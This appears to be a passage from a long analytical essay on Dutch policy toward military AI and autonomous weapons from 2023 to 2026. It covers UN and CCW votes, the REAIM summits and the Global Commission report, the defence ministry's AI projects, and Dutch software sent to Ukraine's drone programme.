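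This time 166 countries voted in favour, 3 voted against and 15 abstained. The country-by-country record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists the Netherlands among those in favour, along with the United States, Britain and South Korea. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, India, Israel and Turkey abstained, and so did Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states.

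The Dutch vote fits the ministers' promise in the June 2023 letter to work through the UN. It also fits their refusal to negotiate outside the CCW, because the Assembly had arranged consultations and left any negotiations for later. Still, the Netherlands had helped create a second forum in which no single country has a veto.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

The Netherlands also took on a larger role in the CCW by chairing its expert group, a position it has held since 2024 for a term that runs through 2026. In answers to two D66 MPs, the government described the aim as consensus on elements of future agreements about autonomous weapons (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini*, 2026). Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius was defence minister by then, but the government still argued, much as it had in 2022, that new agreements on military AI would work only if the states developing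 the most advanced AI took part.

Those states were the obstacle. In November 2025 the First Committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to call on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 4 September, during the expert group's last session before the CCW's review conference, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition made it doubtful that the group would agree on any outcome. The group adopted a heavily weakened report.

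The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Netherlands was not among them, perhaps because it chaired the expert group and would have found it harder to broker a compromise while sponsoring one side's text.

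*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and agrees with the news agencies on the result. The majority first planned to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the proposed wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the mention of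 prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States therefore have until 2028 to develop an instrument whose legal force they have not settled. The phrase they deleted in the last hours described the Dutch position, a ban on some weapons and rules for the others. States can still put both into the instrument, but their mandate no longer includes that wording, and any state can block the result.

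Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair of the conference, called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, as Van Dijk and Hammelburg proposed in the Tweede Kamer in December 2022. The ministers' doubt about a treaty without the major military powers remains reasonable. Staying in the CCW was supposed to bring those powers into an agreement, but after four more years they had not accepted even the word "negotiate".

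### What the ministry was building

While diplomats argued about the rules, Ollongren's ministry was spending more on the technology. For years the Netherlands had been among the NATO members that spent least on defence research. In the 2022 defence white paper, Ollongren's first large policy document as minister, the cabinet added about €5 billion a year to the defence budget, and the 2023 budget was 40 percent higher than the 2022 budget. Priorities included innovation and "information-driven" operations, in which units collect and combine data from many sensors to decide faster than an opponent can. The ministry's vision for 2035, published in 2020 before Ollongren became minister, already included plans for AI and partially autonomous systems under meaningful human control.

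The Data Science and AI Strategy for 2023 to 2027 made these plans more specific. The ministry wanted to use AI in five areas: drones and other unmanned systems, intelligence and support for commanders' decisions, supply and maintenance, running the organisation, and safety.

The Call to Action invited other states to write national strategies of this kind. The ministry promised guidelines for documenting how an algorithm works, what choices its makers made and how staff use it. It also planned a system for verifying that AI meets its specification, validating that it does what users need, and accrediting it, meaning that someone with authority has approved it. These safeguards would be useful for decision support, where a commander may never see how the software arrived at a recommendation.

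Most of the AI projects were still at the research stage. A data laboratory in the ministry's IT command was looking for ways to detect submarines in satellite images. The army had been experimenting since 2019 with unmanned ground vehicles, including the THeMIS made by Milrem Robotics, and had sent a platoon equipped with armed vehicles to Lithuania for further trials. The army's developers concentrated on vehicles that find their own route and on software that recognises and tracks possible targets for an operator.

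The army wanted autonomy so that a few people could supervise many machines, and so that a machine could continue its task when an enemy jammed the connection to its operator. Both capabilities make meaningful human control harder to maintain. One person watching a dozen vehicles has less attention for each, and nobody can stop a vehicle that has lost its connection. If such a vehicle is armed, people have to control it mostly beforehand, by limiting where it may go, how long it may operate and what it may attack. These limits are close to the criteria that Hoekstra and Ollongren had accepted in June 2022 as a basis for regulation.

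The ELSA Lab Defence (ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects) studies such questions. The Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of government, companies and researchers, created the ELSA labs with the Dutch science funder, and universities and defence organisations jointly run this one. Its researchers look for ways to build ethical and legal requirements into specifications and purchasing, and to teach soldiers and policymakers about them. They work on realistic cases, such as terrain analysis for helicopter missions, and dilemmas, such as whether to choose a simpler model that people can understand or a more accurate one that they cannot. The lab is a research network, so its findings affect practice only as far as the ministry writes them into contracts and orders.

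### Drones and AI companies in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gave the ministry a reason to move faster. At a conference in Berlin in November 2023, Ollongren said Europe had to relearn deterrence and called for "creative and unorthodox measures" to produce more weapons (Ollongren (2023), in *Toespraak minister Kajsa Ollongren van Defensie Berlin Security Conference*). She did not mention drones or AI, but within three months they were part of Dutch aid.

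On 14 February 2024 the Netherlands announced that it would join the drone coalition for Ukraine, a group of countries led by Latvia. Ollongren told Reuters reporter Deutsch that drones were very important in the war and that the coalition would raise production, use the latest technology and provide "exactly what Ukraine needs". Countries that had been helping separately could now respond together and more quickly as the fighting changed. The Dutch contribution would include high-tech expertise from commercial companies, and possibly money on top of the €2 billion already set aside for military aid that year. She gave no technical or financial details. *Dutch Defense Minister* (Fenbert, 2024) reported that the Netherlands was already sending drones, but that Ollongren would not say how many.

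Early in 2024 Ollongren also travelled to Ukraine with a delegation of small Dutch companies that develop AI with military uses. She wanted a "win-win situation" in which Dutch software and Ukrainian hardware made Ukraine stronger and more resilient. Several companies returned with contracts, including Avalor AI, which makes software for drone swarms. Its founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, had said in 2022 that the company could train its swarms only in simulation because it had no data from real combat. Ukraine could provide combat experience, and Korthals Altes hoped that the new Ukrainian partners would supply the Dutch ministry after the war.

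The visit drew criticism from IRW, a research group at Utrecht University that studies remote warfare. Three of its researchers, Lauren Gould, Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink, had traced Avalor AI to Project SPEAR, which the ministry started in 2019 to develop autonomous drone swarms that would accompany the THeMIS vehicle. Some of the start-ups involved were reluctant to work on weapons. One entrepreneur did not want the company's drones armed, but admitted being unsure how much say the company would have. According to the researchers, the ministry reassured hesitant partners that their technology would serve purposes other than direct combat and that full autonomy was never on the agenda. Avalor AI had now agreed to combine AI from the project with Ukrainian hardware to build deadlier, more autonomous drones. The group concluded that greater autonomy and lethality were evidently not off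 limits once an opportunity arose. It also warned that involving more companies blurs responsibility, which weakens legal and democratic accountability.

The researchers' strongest argument concerns the first assurance, because drones for the front line serve direct combat, whatever the ministry had told its partners in 2019 or later. Their evidence on autonomy is weaker. A drone that keeps flying when the enemy jams its signal is more independent, but a person may still choose its target. The group's sources do not establish that Avalor AI's software selects and attacks targets by itself, or therefore that the ministry had abandoned its position on fully autonomous weapons. The researchers also doubted how much Ukraine gained, since drones only partly make up for a shortage of artillery. Ukraine's government evidently disagreed, as it was planning to build thousands of long-range drones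 that year.

The contracts expose a gap in the safeguards that Ollongren described to MPs in October 2022. Those safeguards, human control from the design stage and a legal review before use, apply to what the Dutch armed forces develop and buy. When a Dutch company sells software to a Ukrainian manufacturer, Ukraine decides how to use it and is responsible for reviewing the weapon. If the ministry later buys the result, as Korthals Altes hoped, the Dutch review will come after engineers have already shaped the product around Ukraine's wartime needs.

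Ollongren justified the policy on grounds of urgency. This is a strong argument for helping Ukraine, but it does not establish who is responsible when a Dutch algorithm contributes to an unlawful strike. The countries she was working with also did not all share the Dutch approach to regulation. Latvia, which led the drone coalition, and Ukraine both abstained in December 2024 when the Netherlands voted for resolution 79/62.

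The ministry remained interested in Ukrainian experience after Ollongren left office. In May 2026 the government told the two D66 MPs that suitable data for training military AI was scarce, that it was seeking contact with a Ukrainian AI centre, and that it wanted to learn from the battlefield. It planned to test models, for example in simulation, before using them in operations. It was also still investigating how to verify and validate military AI for safe use. The ministry had promised a system for this in a strategy whose period had begun more than three years earlier.

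## The follow-up summits and the Global Commission (2024 to 2026)

Ollongren left office on 2 July 2024, when a new Dutch cabinet took over, and Ruben Brekelmans succeeded her as defence minister. Others continued the REAIM process. The second summit was ten weeks away, and the Global Commission that the hosts had announced in The Hague was about to start meeting.

### The Seoul Blueprint

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands as a co-host. Governments there endorsed a Blueprint for Action, which is non-binding, like the Call to Action, but more specific about what armed forces do with AI. The Blueprint has 20 points (REAIM, 2024). It lists five uses that deserve particular attention, starting with weapons, which the Call never mentioned, followed by decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information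 operations. The endorsers also named international humanitarian law and said that responsible use covers the "entire life cycle" of a system. A legal review shortly before a weapon enters service would not meet that standard by itself, because those who design or later update the software would also have to work within the law.

The Call had promised that people would remain responsible and had stressed "human oversight". In Seoul the endorsers added that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They also wanted armed forces to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". This wording is as close as any REAIM summit text has come to meaningful human control, but like the American Political Declaration, it leaves open what counts as "appropriate".

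The nuclear clause was also new. The endorsers called it especially crucial to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means people would also have to control earlier steps, such as the production of a software-generated warning that a president relies on when making the final decision.

Brekelmans and the foreign minister, David van Weel, counted 61 endorsing countries in the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The Global Commission (GC REAIM) counted 63 in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The ministers' letter is the more recent of the two, so late endorsements do not explain the difference. The Commission counted 58 endorsements for the Call to Action, one more than Just Security did in March 2023.

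The United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China, which had endorsed the Call, did not. China's reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the nuclear clause or to the Blueprint's friendly mention of the American declaration, which China has not joined. It may also have preferred to work through the UN, as its representative in The Hague had asked countries to do. These are guesses, and there is reason to doubt the nuclear explanation. The United States accepted the clause in Seoul, then a year later voted against a UN demand for human control of nuclear command systems. Evidently a nuclear power could accept such language in a voluntary text.

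### The Global Commission's report

The Commission was the main follow-up to the 2023 summit, where the Dutch foreign ministry launched it to bring together the separate groups working on military AI and give governments, armed forces and industry concrete recommendations. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, ran the secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired 17 commissioners, and about 30 experts advised them. The commissioners included Stuart Russell, who had called for prohibitions at the summit, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher. Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, who like Russell was one of the summit's sharper critics, joined the expert group and reviewed drafts.

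Governments also commented on the drafts, including the defence ministries of the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Britain, Kenya and Singapore. The commissioners took sole responsibility for the final text. They published it on 23 September 2025, and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented it to the UN General Assembly.

The commissioners' central idea is responsibility by design. Developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and keep checking them until they retire it. Ollongren had told MPs something similar in October 2022. The commissioners applied the idea to military organisations as well as machines. Engineers should design systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators", and institutions should give those operators the training and the means to understand the systems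 they use. Without that support, operators could be held responsible for systems they do not control, which was also a weakness of the standard in the Call.

GC REAIM made five core recommendations:

1. Base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and spell out which uses are unlawful.
2. Agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to use nuclear weapons stays under human control.
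3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with training and rigorous testing.
4. Set up a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society, which could grow out of a yearly REAIM meeting.
5. Create a centrally coordinated network of experts to share knowledge and help states that have less of it.

The nuclear recommendation is weaker than it appears, because the commissioners wrote that states could pursue it through either an international agreement or national policy declarations, and a later government can withdraw a declaration. It is also narrower than the Seoul clause, because it covers the authorisation to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make that decision. None of the five core recommendations asks for a ban on autonomous weapons.

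### Resolutions on military AI at the UN

In autumn 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, separate from those on autonomous weapons. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only Russia and North Korea voted against. The Assembly then adopted it as resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asks the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others. His report appeared in June 2025.

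The two countries followed it with resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5 on 1 December 2025. It provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where states would discuss the secretary-general's report, proposals for norms and possible next steps, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The resolution set no rules, but American diplomats argued that it risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

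The Assembly also adopted a resolution demanding that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Their lack of support was a poor sign for the Commission's second recommendation, which only the nuclear powers can carry out.

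### A Coruña and Pathways to Action

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, some months later than planned. More than 1,500 people registered, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Exteriores clausura en A Coruna el mayor debate mundial*, and 85 countries attended. The outcome document, Pathways to Action, has 28 points and deals mostly with putting the earlier principles into practice.

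Much of the text, which REAIM published, would be useful to a defence ministry. Its endorsers want armed forces to keep audit trails, report incidents, test each system for defined uses and involve its future operators in development. They suggest that each government name a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They propose that countries share methods for legal reviews, visit one another's facilities and consider crisis-communication arrangements. They also warn that AI may advance faster than methods for checking it.

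The audit trails could matter a great deal for decision support, because a good record would let investigators see what information an officer had before approving a target and how long the approval took. The testing provisions will probably be harder to meet, given the Dutch ministry's slow progress on verification.

Pathways to Action is weaker on human control than the Seoul Blueprint. The endorsers agreed that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which is clearer than anything in the two earlier texts. But they dropped the Blueprint's reference to human control over the use of force and its nuclear clause. They also agreed that the level of human involvement a system needs would depend on the context, the technology and human factors "such as training and fatigue". That wording is as ambiguous as the Call's remark about human limitations.

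Only 35 countries had endorsed the text when the summit closed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The number had risen to 40 by late February, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. The list includes Austria, which had not endorsed the Call in 2023, as well as Ukraine and three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan). Poland and the three Baltic states are not on it.

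The United States and China both attended but declined to endorse the summit's text. At least one of them had agreed to the text at each earlier summit. Dawn reported that several delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies, which made some countries hesitate over any joint agreement. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers in Singapore, adds that the process had lost momentum because of the delay. It rejects the explanation that the new UN track drew states away, on the grounds that the Netherlands and South Korea had themselves sponsored the UN resolutions.

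Whatever the sponsors intended, other governments could now appear constructive by voting for a UN resolution on talks, which required much less of them than audit trails and testing. More than 160 states voted for such a resolution, while 45 endorsed Pathways to Action. The large majorities in New York are therefore better evidence that states were interested in discussion than that they agreed about practice.

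RSIS also found only two of the Commission's five recommendations in the text, those on law and ethics and on national policies. These are the two that each government can interpret and apply at home. The endorsers took note of the Commission's report but left out a binding nuclear commitment, a permanent dialogue and a central expert network. They did propose regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs, a looser version of the network.

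### How the Dutch argument changed

In February 2023 Hoekstra had urged governments to act before armies used AI in battle. By autumn 2025 Dutch diplomats were telling the First Committee that AI was "already heavily impacting armed conflict" (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*).

Brekelmans (2026) opened his A Coruña speech, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, with an example of the technology's success. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from hiding places inside Russia against Russia's bomber fleet. He said the drones "navigated autonomously, identified their targets, and struck with precision". Taken literally, that describes an autonomous weapon system. Brekelmans did not mention what Ukrainian operators decided during the attack, and later in the speech he called it "unacceptable" to entrust machines with life-and-death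 decisions without proper human agency and control. A parked bomber is easier to recognise as a lawful target than a person who may or may not be a fighter. He did not draw that distinction, which would have partly reconciled the two statements.

He was more open about the dangers than Ollongren had been in her statement at the end of the first summit. He said that AI could misidentify targets, multiply errors and blur accountability, and that algorithms "do not feel doubt, responsibility, or mercy". But he asked for little new law. He wanted trustworthy systems and the expert network that the Commission had recommended, and he told the other governments that "regulation must be practical".

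The letter that Brekelmans and Van Weel had sent to parliament on 15 December 2025 explains this caution. A year earlier, MPs had adopted a motion by Olger van Dijk of the centrist party NSC that asked the government to keep leading the international dialogue on military AI and, if possible, reach international norms. The ministers replied that the Netherlands must not fall behind in AI capabilities while the United States and China were investing heavily, and that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms. They still promised "ambitious but achievable" steps towards regulation, but now presented the Dutch role in REAIM partly as a source of influence.

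Ollongren had made a similar argument about competition in 2022, but the government's expectations of diplomacy had since changed. In 2023 it had described international agreement on norms as its eventual aim, and by the end of 2025 it was explaining why such agreement would be hard to reach.

In A Coruña, Brekelmans told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". All would be safer if everyone showed restraint, but none wants to be the only one holding back. If he is right, a voluntary text can help only by giving governments some assurance about what others are doing. The exchanges and visits in Pathways to Action could provide a little of this assurance, but mostly among countries that already trust one another. Brekelmans cited the speed of Russia and China as the reason for urgency, but neither has endorsed the document.

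Derk Boswijk, one of the MPs who had been wary of a treaty in the 2022 debate, gave a different reason for wanting rules. By August 2026 he was state secretary for defence, and in a speech in Rome, published by the Dutch government, he described a Ukrainian command post where a screen counted the Russian soldiers killed. The number rose from 140 to 211 during his two-hour visit. Boswijk defended Ukraine's use of AI but said that something about the screens had not felt right. He wanted to keep people "in the loop", and he wanted a clear legal framework so that no soldier would be reprimanded because of vague rules. The Singapore researchers had been unsure whether there would be another REAIM summit, but Boswijk announced that the next one would take place in Kenya in 2027.

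### The Geneva exchanges and after

States and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the exchanges that resolution 80/58 had set up. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and make escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Experts gave examples including the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used that year to help identify targets in Iran.

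The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) called for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision support, until international rules and effective safeguards were in place. That would go well beyond anything a REAIM summit has considered and would cover software that several armed forces already use. Russia opposed any binding measure. The participants agreed that more talks would be useful but agreed on little else.

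On 30 October 2026 the First Committee gave those talks a firmer basis by approving, with 171 votes in favour, a third Dutch and South Korean resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). This brings the UN closer to the permanent dialogue that the Commission wanted. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), Vestner and Cleobury had thought the Geneva meeting might lead to a single forum that would replace the present patchwork, but they expected the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

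In June the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a "global, permanent platform". Its director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October Geiss announced voluntary guidelines for industry and a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, but he was vague about what the forum would do. The centre could become the hub of the expert network that the A Coruña summit left out. The American funding suggests that the United States objects less to discussing military AI than to a process in which states might vote on rules.

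The Commission's nuclear recommendation has made no comparable progress. Major powers came closest to a new commitment in November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In Bessent's description, "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button, and without a text, others cannot hold either country to specific wording.

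### Ollongren's posts in the European Union

On 23 June 2025 the Council of the European Union appointed Ollongren its special representative for human rights. Her duties included supporting the EU's work on compliance with international humanitarian law. On 1 September 2026 she became secretary-general of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. She does not appear to have said anything substantial in public about military AI in either post. The service helps EU countries coordinate their positions at the UN, but they differ on military AI. Austria wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, France voted against the resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, and Poland has not endorsed Pathways to Action.
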